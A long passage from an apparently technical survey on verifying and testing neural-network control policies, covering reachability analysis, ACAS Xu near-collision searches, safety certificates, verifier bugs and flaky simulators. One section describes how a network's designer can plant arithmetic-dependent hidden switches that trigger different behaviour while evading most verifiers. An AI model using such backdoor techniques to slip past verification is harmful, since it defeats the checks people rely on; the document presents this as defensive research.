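On VCAS, PREMAP was about 500 times as fast as the exact method but missed 9% of the unsafe set. PREMAP's maps had no approximation error, while those of the two probabilistic methods had errors of up to 0.5%. Errors that small are probably acceptable when choosing where to retrain a policy. But because 9% to 25% of the unsafe set is missing, an engineer cannot treat the rest of the map as safe.

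Other methods estimate how likely an unsafe action is without mapping where it happens. Early versions assumed particular kinds of sensor noise or dealt mainly with classifiers. The newer PT-LiRPA adds probabilistic reasoning to linear bounds and needs no particular noise model. As with the rule of three, a low upper bound on the probability of failure can be correct and still not reveal a defect as narrow as the spike.

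### What a single-decision proof leaves out

A proof covers only the inputs in $X$, which someone has to choose. The ACAS Xu property about approaching aircraft covers about one part in 40 million of the inputs a network accepts, which include distances up to 60,760 feet and aircraft flying in any direction.

For many policies, it isn't clear which property to prove, as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones showed. Whether a single Go move is a mistake can also depend on dozens of later moves. Even for a simple rule such as "never drive forward when an obstacle is ahead", someone must define which sensor readings count as an obstacle.

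A safe decision can also lead to an unsafe one. A verifier can prove that the stopping vehicle never advances too far in one move when the gap is between 5 and 10 metres, but a vehicle that starts with a gap of 8.02 metres crashes on its second move. The map of unsafe decisions contains only the interval around 4.01 metres, so it includes only a third of the starts that end in a crash. Researchers have also found collisions in simulated runs of ACAS Xu, even though many of its single-decision properties hold.

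The proof for 5 to 10 metres does not rule out a crash because the first move takes the vehicle out of that range. If $u(x) \le x$ held for every gap from 0 to 10 metres, and the vehicle never moved backwards, each move would end at another gap covered by the proof, and no run could end in a crash.

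## Proving properties of whole runs

To prove that no run of a policy can fail, a verifier has to compute which states the policy can reach in its environment. It can work forward from the starting states or backward from the failures.

Software engineers have long checked ordinary programs in a similar way. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes model checking, which explores every possible execution of a discrete model of a program, for example to show that the program never locks up. A vehicle's gap can take infinitely many values, so a verifier can't explore the vehicle's runs one at a time and has to handle whole sets of states.

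### Forward reachability

Forward reachability computes, for each step $t$, a set $R_t$ that contains every state the system could be in by then.

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape $R_0$, usually a box.
2. Bound the actions that the network can choose anywhere in the current set, as in a single-decision proof.
3. Put those states and actions through the equations of the environment, with every allowed disturbance, and enclose the results in the next set.
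4. Stop if that set contains a failure. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

If $F$ gives the next state, $\pi$ is the policy and $E$ is the set of allowed disturbances, then

$$R_{t+1} \supseteq \{F(x, \pi(x), \epsilon) : x \in R_t,\ \epsilon \in E\}.$$

If none of the sets contains a failure state, no run of that length can fail. If one does, the policy may still be safe, because the sets usually include some states that no run reaches.

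In the stopping example, starts between 5 and 10 metres lead to gaps between 2.5 and 5 metres. That range includes the spike, so after the second move the gaps lie between −1.995 and 2.5 metres. These limits are exact, so at least one start in the original range leads to a crash.

If the vehicle starts with a gap between 0 and 4 metres, the gap after one step is between 0 and 2 metres. The new range lies inside the old one, so the vehicle can never leave the old range, and one step of analysis proves that it won't crash in a run of any length. When an analysis finds no such range, its proof covers only a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

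### Why the enclosures get looser

Suppose the vehicle starts 2 to 3 metres from the wall, and at those distances it always advances half the gap. A simple verifier bounds the gap and the move with separate intervals, then subtracts. For the first step, it subtracts a move of 1 to 1.5 metres from a gap of 2 to 3 metres and gets a new gap of 0.5 to 2 metres.

| Moves made | True range of gaps | Range from simple intervals |
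|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.5 to 1.75 |

After two moves, the verifier reports that a crash is possible when it isn't. Its calculation includes a vehicle that advances 1.5 metres from 2 metres away from the wall, but the policy advances that far only from 3 metres away. The true range of distances halves with every move while the computed range grows by half, so the computed range is 3 times too wide after one move and 9 times too wide after two.

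Boxes add another error when the state has several dimensions. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that holds it is 1.41 times as wide. Ten such turns, with a new box drawn after each, make the enclosure 32 times too wide.

Exact sets would avoid all this, but they often can't be computed. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, so no algorithm can give the answer in every case.

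One remedy is to split the starting set into smaller pieces. For starts between 2 and 2.1 metres, the same crude interval calculation gives a range of 0.4 to 0.625 metres after two moves, which rules out a crash. But splitting only delays the growth of the intervals, and the number of pieces multiplies with every extra dimension. Marzari and colleagues list both problems as limits of this kind of analysis.

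The other remedy is to analyse several steps at once. A solver given both moves together can calculate that the final gap is a quarter of the starting gap, so it gets the true range. But the problem then contains a copy of the network for each step, and soon becomes too slow to solve as steps are added. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compromise by analysing 47 steps as four blocks of ten and one of seven, with a box around the states at the end of each block.

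### Backward reachability

Backward reachability starts from the failures and finds the states that lead to them. In the stopping example, a failure is any gap below zero. One move earlier, the gap must have been in about (4.005, 4.015), because the vehicle advances too far only from that interval. One move before that, it must have been in (8.010, 8.030), because the vehicle reaches the first interval only by halving a gap twice as large. The move before that would have to start about 16 metres away, which is outside the allowed range, so the search ends.

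These two intervals are therefore all the failing starts, for runs of any length. A single-decision check misses the second. The search didn't need a score or a guess about which starts are dangerous, and the narrowness of the spike didn't affect the result.

Stepping back is harder with a larger network because nobody can simply run it in reverse. Akinwande and colleagues describe the network and the environment as constraints, then use a solver to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the next state can land in the target. These values form a box. The solver needs initial limits, and starting with the whole operating range gives a very loose box, so they use each box as the limits for the next attempt until it stops shrinking. On a model of a rotating aircraft with six state variables, their box five steps back filled 0.02% of the operating range, compared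 with 63% for an earlier tool's box.

When disturbances can affect a run, a proof has to distinguish states that may reach a target from states that must, meaning they reach it whatever the disturbances. Suppose the stopping vehicle can slip by up to 10 centimetres either way on each move and should end up within 1 metre of the wall. From 1.8 metres or less it must succeed, but from 2.2 metres it may succeed, if it slips the right way. A proof that the policy avoids failure uses the states that may fail, and remains sound if the computed set includes extra states. A proof that the policy reaches a goal uses the states that must succeed, and remains sound if the computed set leaves some out.

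### Searching back from near collisions in ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is designed to prevent collisions, but most proofs about its networks concern single decisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the whole system keeps aircraft apart at all the speeds and angles it was designed for. The networks they studied compress an early prototype's lookup table by a factor of about 1,000, so the findings don't apply to the table or to later versions of ACAS Xu.

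They made the conditions as favourable as possible. The intruder aircraft flies straight at a constant speed. The system's own aircraft also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory instantly and exactly, turning at 1.5 degrees a second for weak advice and 3 degrees for strong. The sensors are perfect. Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just beyond the networks' range, and counts as a failure if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation left. Any near collision must therefore be the system's fault, unlike in earlier simulations, where sensor noise or other errors could have caused it.

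Bak and Tran avoided having to bound the networks' outputs. They rounded the relative position, heading and speeds to a grid before running the network, a step they call state quantisation. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advice, so one run of the network per cell captures its behaviour exactly, however large the network is. The search works backward:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into small pieces, each with a particular last command.
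2. For each piece, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. This is possible because the equations of motion are linear while the command stays fixed.
3. Run the network for every grid cell that this earlier set touches, once for each of the five commands that might have come before. Keep the cells where the network would have issued the command in question.
4. Repeat from the cells that remain. If none remain, that piece is safe. If the search gets back to a separation of more than 60,760 feet, it has found an encounter that ends in a near collision.

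The first attempt used a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 pieces. It usually found a near collision within a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounter with the original networks and no rounding, and the aircraft still came too close.

If a replay is safe, the procedure halves the grid spacings in turn and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this ends in either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a near collision in the original one. A proof for the rounded system doesn't show that the original is safe. For example, the stopping vehicle is provably safe if it rounds its gap to the nearest 10 centimetres, but a search with a 1-centimetre grid would find the crash.

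Bak and Tran found many near collisions in the original system and describe four in detail. Speeds are in feet per second.

| Own speed | Intruder's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back |
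| 964 | 1,198 | The system kept advising a right turn in the last few seconds, when stopping the turn would probably have avoided the near collision |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switched from weak left to strong right 17 seconds before the end |

In the first case, a longer range might solve the problem. The second is more worrying because there would have been no near collision without the system. Developers usually judge collision-avoidance systems by how much they reduce the total number of near collisions in simulation, and a system can do well by that measure while causing a few new ones. In the fourth case, the advice switched just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles are the same direction but at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause.

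### A partial proof and 300 million simulations

Many of the near collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next assumed that the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With a grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was unsafe, and refining the grid led them to the near collision at 964 feet per second shown in the table.

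This proof checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,000 feet per second, would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could cover the time in between by enlarging the sets, but they did not do this.

They also compared their search with random simulation, running 150 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude and another 150 million in which the vertical separation shrank over time. They drew the conditions evenly from the whole operating range.

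| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Random encounters per near collision | 88,000 | 21 million |
| Highest own speed in any random near collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Highest own speed in a near collision from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Random simulation found failures only for slow aircraft, so an engineer who relied on it might have concluded that the system is safe above 500 feet per second. The rates in the first row don't predict how often real aircraft would come too close, because real encounters are not spread evenly over the operating range.

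An earlier study by Julian and Kochenderfer used forward analysis to prove the safety of a simpler system related to ACAS Xu, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. The proof took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran fixed the same speeds for their larger networks and finished in 61 seconds, or about two hours of processor time if all 128 processors were busy. The earlier method can also allow for sensor errors, imprecise turns and slow pilots, so the two proofs are not equally strong.

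### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate proves something about whole runs without following any of them. It is a function of the state that satisfies a few conditions, none of which looks more than one step ahead. A barrier certificate $B$ must satisfy three:

$$B(x) \le 0 \ \text{ for every starting state } x,$$

$$B(x) > 0 \ \text{ for every failure state } x,$$

$$B(x) \le 0 \ \Rightarrow\ B(\text{next}(x)) \le 0 .$$

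A run begins with $B$ at or below zero and no step can raise it above zero, so the run never reaches a failure. For the stopping vehicle with starts between 0 and 4 metres, $B(x) = x(x-4)$ works. It is at or below zero exactly when the gap is between 0 and 4 metres and positive when the vehicle has hit the wall, and halving a gap in that range keeps it there.

A Lyapunov certificate proves that the system settles at a target state $x^*$. It is a continuous function $V$ with

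$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(\text{next}(x)) < V(x) \ \text{ for every other state } x .$$

On the range from 0 to 4 metres, $V(x) = x$ is a Lyapunov certificate for the target $x^* = 0$, because every move brings the vehicle closer to the wall. This certificate proves that the vehicle gets arbitrarily close to the wall, while the barrier certificate proves that the vehicle never hits it. A vehicle that never moves has a barrier certificate but no Lyapunov certificate, because $V$ would not decrease.

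For complicated systems, engineers often can't write down such a function, so they train a second network to be the certificate. Training pushes it to meet the conditions on sampled states, but it may violate them at any of the states in between. A verifier therefore combines the policy, the environment's equations and the certificate into a single function and searches for a state where $B(x) \le 0$ but $B(\text{next}(x)) > 0$. This search involves only one step, so the branch-and-bound tools for single decisions can do it, although they have to cover the whole region where the certificate applies. If they find a violation, the engineer can add it to the training data, retrain the certificate and check again.

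Suppose training produced $B(x) = x(x-10)$ for the stopping vehicle. The verifier would return a gap of 4.01 metres, where $B$ rises from −24 to 24 in one move. If the allowed starts are between 0 and 4 metres, this violation shows only that the certificate is bad, because the vehicle never reaches a gap of 4.01 metres from there. If they are between 0 and 10 metres, no certificate exists, because some of those starts lead to a crash. The engineer can't distinguish these cases from the violation alone and has to look for an actual crash from an allowed start.

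Certificates have no fixed time horizon, so errors don't build up from step to step. But Marzari and colleagues note that verification remains difficult, because checking a learned certificate is itself a hard network-verification problem. In 2026, three verifiers completely solved the cersyve benchmark, which poses this problem only for small systems.

### How far the tools reach in 2026

Akinwande and colleagues' method, FaBRIC, analyses part of a run forward and the rest backward, then checks whether the two resulting sets of states overlap. This keeps both analyses short. In the stopping example, starts between 8.1 and 10 metres lead to gaps between 4.05 and 5 metres after one move. Working back one move from a collision gives gaps strictly between 4.005 and 4.015 metres. The sets don't overlap, so a vehicle from any of those starts can't crash within two moves. For starts between 8 and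 8.1 metres, the sets do overlap, and some of those starts lead to a crash.

Proving that a policy reaches a goal requires showing that the forward set lies entirely inside the set of states from which the policy is certain to succeed. FaBRIC finds that second set by sampling states and keeping those from which every outcome lands in the goal. It then fits a box inside the states it kept and checks the whole box with a forward analysis.

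They tested FaBRIC on three systems. TORA is a cart with an actuator, Unicycle is a simplified car, and Attitude is the six-variable aircraft model. They trained networks of three sizes for each system. For the largest networks, the table shows how long it took to prove that the system both reaches its goal and avoids failure.

| System | State variables | Steps | Time simulated | Forward analysis alone | FaBRIC |
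|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 20 | 2 s | 3 s | 26 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 10 s | 2,928 s | 793 s |
| Attitude | 6 | 10 | 1 s | 7,223 s | 14,841 s |

FaBRIC was faster overall only on Unicycle. On Attitude, FaBRIC was quicker at proving that the system avoids failure, but proving that the system reaches the goal took longer than the whole forward analysis. With either method, proving both properties for one second of the aircraft's motion took at least two hours. The starting sets are also small. The car starts in a square 0.05 units wide, while its operating range is 24 units across.

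The three systems come from ARCH-COMP, the yearly event that also compares falsification tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report the latest round for neural controllers in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. In the 2025 round, five tools attempted 12 benchmarks. According to Kresse and colleagues, none of the tools could prove a docking spacecraft safe from its full set of starting states, even though the specification covers only 40 steps.

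Kresse and colleagues proved their own docking controllers safe from a larger set of starting states and over more than 850 steps. Like Bak and Tran's rounded system, these controllers give the same output throughout each cell of a grid, so analysing the network adds no error. All the looseness in the bounds comes from the equations of motion. Proofs can therefore cover hundreds of steps when a controller is designed to be easy to verify, but this result does not extend to the ordinary networks in the competition.

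### Repairing a policy with a failed proof

When a verifier finds a possible failure, changing only the last action before the failure may not prevent it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from an obstacle, it cannot stop in time whatever it does next, so the repair has to change its earlier actions. Retraining can change them, but it also changes the policy in other situations and may introduce new failures.

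Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, uses the failed proof to decide which actions to change. It runs a forward analysis until it finds a box of states that would lead to a failure, then tries other actions for that box. If none is safe, it goes back one step and looks for an action that allows two safe steps, then back another step for three, and so on. Different failures may require different actions in the same grid cell, so a solver looks for one action per cell that meets all these requirements and stays close to the original policy. ReachECO then verifies the repaired policy again, because the repair may send the system to new states. It ends with a proof or reports that it couldn't find a repair.

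In the stopping example, there would be no need to go back, because removing the spike makes the last move before every crash safe.

The controllers in the experiments are networks that training turns into logic circuits with a finite grid of inputs.

| Task | Controllers | Cells changed | Time to verify and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping distance from the car ahead | 5 | 12.6% on average | 19 s on average |
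| Docking a spacecraft | 3 | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15, 23 and 65 minutes |
| Steering a car past obstacles | 1 | 39 | 42 s |

All nine controllers ended with a proof of safety. For the car-following task, the proof covers runs of any length, and the controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When similar controllers were retrained for another 200,000 steps, none passed every safety test. The third docking controller had failed in about a quarter of test runs, but repairing it changed fewer than one in 100,000 of its cells.

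ReachECO is faster when it can use a set of states that already make a crash unavoidable. On a smaller version of the car-following task, it took 163 seconds on average without such a set, 29 seconds when it learned these states along the way, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start.

The obstacle task shows that a repair may not fix a real fault. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis reported a possible collision at the third step. Some of the cells that ReachECO changed are in places that the simulated runs almost never visited. Rare collisions may have occurred there, or the enclosures may have been too loose, and Kresse and colleagues can't tell which. The repair made the proof possible in either case.

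The method also requires a grid. For an ordinary ReLU network, Kresse and colleagues used another technique to add a small patch network, but the verifier couldn't handle the patched network, so they never obtained a proof.

### Dependence on the model of the environment

All these proofs are about equations, and they apply to a real system only if the equations allow for everything the system can do. Marzari and colleagues say the dynamics must be known or safely approximated. For example, the proof that the stopping vehicle is safe from 0 to 4 metres assumes an exact sensor, so it doesn't cover the attack that adds 10 centimetres to every reading.

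A counterexample depends less on the model than a proof does, because the equations need to be right about only one run. Bak and Tran's assumptions are idealised, but two aircraft can fly straight at constant speed with good sensors, so the near collisions they found reveal a real defect in the networks. Their proof for fast aircraft relies on the same assumptions and no longer applies if the intruder turns.

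Adding disturbances to the model makes a proof more widely applicable but harder to obtain, because each disturbance enlarges the sets at every step. Akinwande and colleagues include a disturbance of at most 0.0001 in one variable of the Unicycle model and none in the Attitude model.

Some disturbances are too strong for any policy to withstand. Bak and Tran note that an intruder can make the system unsafe if it is faster than the system's own aircraft and manoeuvres to hit it. Safety therefore cannot be proved in a model that allows every manoeuvre. If the model limits the intruder's manoeuvres, the proof holds only for intruders that stay within those limits.

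## Whether results can be repeated and trusted

Systematic methods should be easy to repeat because anyone can rerun the same procedure, although some simulators give different results for the same test. A proof's reliability depends on the program that produced it as well as on the equations it assumes, and a verifier with a bug may give the same wrong answer every time.

### Verifiers that prove false properties

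When a verifier reports a proof and nobody can find a counterexample, there is usually no independent way to check the proof. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a competition benchmark built from vision transformers. No competing tool found a counterexample, but Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, got round this by training networks that contain counterexamples only they know about. Each property says that a network gives the correct label to every input in a small box around some starting input. They planted a counterexample in five steps:

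1. Pick a random starting input and its correct label.
2. Pick a random point near a corner of the box, and a wrong label for it.
3. Train the network to give the wrong label at that point, but stop pushing once the wrong label's score is 0.01 ahead.
4. At the same time, attack the network elsewhere in the box and train it to give the correct label at every point the attack finds.
5. Attack the finished network much harder, and keep the planted counterexample only if these attacks find nothing.

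The third and fourth steps conflict because fixing the network at one point tends to break it at another. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the attacks from up to 300 recent rounds together. When they used only the latest round in a test on four kinds of network, no counterexample stayed hidden. The surviving counterexamples are like the spike in the stopping example, but with many more inputs. In one network with 25 inputs, each box extended 0.5 in every direction, and the planted points were on average 0.00026 from an input that the network labelled correctly.

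The finished benchmark has 206 properties with hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. A verifier that reports a proof of any of these properties must have a bug, and three well-known tools reported such proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each, in one of its two modes, reported false proofs for all ten properties of two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its mean. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 29 of 30 properties on three other networks.

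α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they compute bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. It assumed that the pooling window always moves by its own width, and it silently produced wrong bounds when the window moved by a different amount. A user who checked one tool against the other would have seen them agree. Rerunning the tool would not have helped either, because α,β-CROWN repeated its false proofs with each of five random seeds. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver.

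A verifier can pass this test and still have a serious bug. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making them discard a random share of the new cases each time they split the problem. On the four networks in this experiment, neither tool reported a false proof until the share reached at least 38%. Below that share, the remaining cases were probably still too hard to finish within the time limit.

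### Rounding errors

Even a correct proof may be about a slightly different network from the one in use. Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, but computers store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. In single precision, the next number after $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to $2^{24}$ therefore changes nothing, and the order of a sum affects the answer:

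$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

A neural network computes many sums, and the order in which it adds the terms can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs it processes at once.

Rounding usually has a tiny effect. In the stopping example, the three spike terms cancel in exact arithmetic for gaps between 4.02 and 10 metres. In single precision they may leave a residue of about a millimetre, because they involve numbers in the thousands. This residue doesn't matter, because the vehicle still stops at least 2 metres from the wall. But rounding can invalidate a proof when the property holds by a very small margin.

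In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for cases where an ordinary image classifier mislabels an image despite a proof that it will not. They darkened an image until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not alter its label. They then used the verifier to find the altered image that came closest to being mislabelled, and nudged its pixels at random, by at most two ten-millionths at a time, looking for a version that the running network mislabelled. They tried 64 images on each of five ways of running the network in the PyTorch library, and found an image that contradicted the proof in 82 of the 320 cases.

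Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of proving slightly more than is claimed, for instance proving safety for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999. They argue that no one has established how large the margin needs to be, and that someone who designs the network can magnify its rounding errors.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed by building examples that such a designer can give a network a hidden switch that depends on how the computer does its arithmetic. One switch adds up 512 ones, then adds $2^{53}$ and subtracts it. In double precision, adding from left to right gives 512. If $2^{53}$ comes first, rounding removes every 1 and the result is 0. The network can use this difference to turn on completely different behaviour.

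The host network recognised handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy, which fell to 0.11% when a switch was triggered. A graphics processor running PyTorch triggered one of the switches when it handled images one at a time, but not ten at a time. Szász and colleagues then tried to verify the networks using eight tools in ten set-ups.

| What the switch detects | Where it was triggered | Verifier set-ups that caught it |
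|---|---|---|
| Order of a sum, easiest version | 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Order of a sum, harder version | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Order of a sum, 512 ones | 0 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Single or double precision | 1 of 2 precisions | 0 of 10 |

They argue that a verifier should catch the third switch, even though none of their environments triggered it, because nobody can list every order in which a computer might add the numbers. They also attribute the four successes on the second switch to luck, since none of the methods guarantees that result.

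An ordinary trained policy is very unlikely to contain a switch like these, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often proofs made in good faith fail in use. The result matters most to someone who receives a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept it. According to Szász and colleagues, one type of verifier would be reliable if it matched the exact order, precision and rounding of the arithmetic on the computer that will run the network. This is more realistic for a controller on a fixed chip than for one on a shared graphics processor. Both papers also suggest restricting the network to coarser numbers, so that rounding errors can be eliminated or strictly bounded.

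### Refereeing the verifiers

Rounding also makes it hard to settle disagreements between verifiers. Until 2026, the yearly VNN-COMP competition accepted counterexamples that violated the problem's constraints by less than a fixed tolerance. Suppose the property is that the stopping vehicle doesn't crash on its next move from any gap between 0 and 4.005 metres. This is true, since even from 4.005 metres the vehicle stops 2.5 millimetres short of the wall, but from 4.00501 metres it crashes. With a tolerance of 0.0001 metres, a gap of 4.00501 metres would count as a counterexample, so the competition could have accepted both a proof and a refutation of the same property.

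In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to lie exactly within the stated range. They ran each submitted input through the network on a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime, ignored whatever output the tool had reported, and put the result into one of three classes:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof is wrong.
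- If the output violates the property only when allowed an error of 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof.
- Otherwise, the counterexample is incorrect.

The fixed version makes the verdict repeatable, although it can't say what the network would do on another computer.

A tool loses 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it earns for a right one, so guessing raises its expected score only if it has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result marked as incorrect or missing its counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955. However, the organisers usually don't know the true answer, so a false proof scores as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample.

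### Proofs that others can check

Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, but checking a claim that none exists means accounting for every allowed input. A verifier can make the second check possible by producing a certificate, a record of the proof steps that a much simpler program can check.

Suppose a verifier reports that the stopping vehicle can't overshoot the wall by a millimetre or more on its next move from a gap between 0 and 4 metres. The spike is off in this range, so the gap after the move is $0.5x$. A counterexample would have to satisfy

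$$0.5x \le -0.001 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -x \le 0.$$

Multiplying the second inequality by 0.5 and adding it to the first gives $0 \le -0.001$, which is impossible. The multipliers 1 and 0.5 are the certificate, and anyone can check them by hand without knowing how the verifier found them. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities like these has no solution.

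For a larger network, the certificate is a tree. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes its structure: each branching point records a case the verifier split, and each endpoint holds the multipliers that rule out one remaining case. A checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic at each endpoint is right. A checker that derived the constraints directly from the network could also have caught the average-pooling bug.

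Certificates let people trust a small checker instead of a large, fast verifier, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Marabou's checker was originally part of Marabou itself. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that researchers have since produced the first certified checker for network verification. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing certificates in exact fractions, so that rounding can't affect the check.

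The main practical obstacle is the size of the proof tree, which grows with the number of splits. That number can be exponential in the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates from competitors as a longer-term goal. Certificates also leave the rounding problem of deployed networks unsolved, because even an exactly checked proof applies only to real-number arithmetic.

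### Simulators that do not repeat themselves

Falsification, sampling and fuzzing all assume that a recorded failure will happen again when the test is rerun. In a simple simulator, fixing the random seed ensures this. More realistic simulators run several programs at once, and the seed doesn't control which finishes first, so the failure may not recur.

*Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that results varied across 30 runs of one driving simulation with identical settings, even without simulated sensor noise. The paper attributes this to slight differences in when the programs exchanged messages and to the solver that planned the car's movements, which did not always return the same answer. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists further causes of variation in tests of a simulated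 rover, including the physics engine, image processing and the time the rover's neural controller takes to run. In another of that paper's tests, the simulator is deterministic, but the system being tested, which assigns elevators to passengers, makes random choices.

Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, partly because of bugs in the simulator and its graphics engine. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that only 1% to 5% of tests were flaky in its set-up, depending on how it defined a failure, and discarded those tests from its dataset. Discarding them makes the simulator look more repeatable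 than it is.

These percentages are the share of tests with inconsistent results. The chance that a failing test will fail again can be far lower than they suggest. Suppose 1,000 tests each have a 1% chance of failing because of an accident of timing. Running each test once will produce about ten failures, and if the tester reruns those ten, there is a 90% chance that none of them fails again. A guided search makes this worse because it keeps the lowest-scoring runs, which favours tests that scored low by chance. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports that flaky simulations are common and can change the results of randomised searches.

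A failure that doesn't recur in every rerun may still be real. If a vehicle crashes in three of ten reruns from the same start, reporting that rate is more useful to its developers than labelling the failure "reproduced" or "not reproduced". Reruns can be slow, however. The CARLA scenarios collected for *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each, so rerunning 100 failures ten times would take about nine days on one machine. CARLA also doesn't record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles actually appeared, so a tester may not be able to tell why two runs differed.

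Different simulators can also give different results for the same test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes digital siblings, which generates tests separately on two simulators and compares the results, on the theory that failures found in both are more reliable. This probably removes some false failures caused by timing. But if only one of the simulators models wet roads properly, a real failure on a wet road will appear only in that one, and a tester who accepts only failures found in both will discard it. Two simulators can also share an error, as the two verifiers did.

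A failure found in simulation may not happen on the physical machine. *SensoDat* (2024), a dataset of simulated drives, notes that drones have behaved differently in real and simulated versions of the same tests. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of robot testing, says that building a simulator as faithful as the real world is costly and often infeasible. Trying to recreate the failure on the real machine is a direct check, but hardware and surroundings also vary, so a single passing attempt doesn't show that the failure can't happen there.

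### Attacks found by hand

By these standards, some ad hoc attacks do better than systematic searches. Simulating Go requires no physics engine, and the cyclic attack was repeatable enough that people learned it and won with it. An attack on a policy whose weights are public can be just as easy to confirm, as long as the policy doesn't change.

The search behind the attack is much harder to evaluate, because people seldom report how long they spent or what they tried without success. Suppose someone reports that the stopping vehicle crashes from 4.01 metres. Crashes may be common if they found this one on their third attempt, but are probably rare if it was their three-hundredth. Jia and Rinard's attack on verified networks shows that an attack designed by people can be reported properly. They state that 238 of their 320 attempts failed and explain why, mainly verifier timeouts and differences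 in rounding between the verifier and the running network.

A team that uses a systematic search can also hide failed attempts by describing only its best settings or its successful runs. Readers then cannot tell whether the search finds failures reliably or the team was lucky.

### What another team needs

When Mazouni and Gotlieb replicated MDPFuzz, they found that the original program did not match the published method. Repeating a test therefore requires the code as well as a description of the algorithm. The table lists what else to report.

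| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Policy weights, numerical precision, hardware and libraries | A retrained policy may fail elsewhere, and the same weights can give different outputs on another computer |
| Versions and settings of the simulator | An update can change the physics or the timing |
| Specification and the code of the oracle | The share of flaky tests in one driving study ranged from 1% to 5% depending on the definition of failure |
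| Random seeds, and failing inputs in full precision | A rounded input may no longer fail |
| Budget, in number of tests as well as hours | A slower computer runs fewer tests in an hour |
| Results of random testing with the same budget | A count of failures means little without something to compare it with |
| Every run of the search, and how often each failure recurred | Successful runs alone make a search look better than it is |

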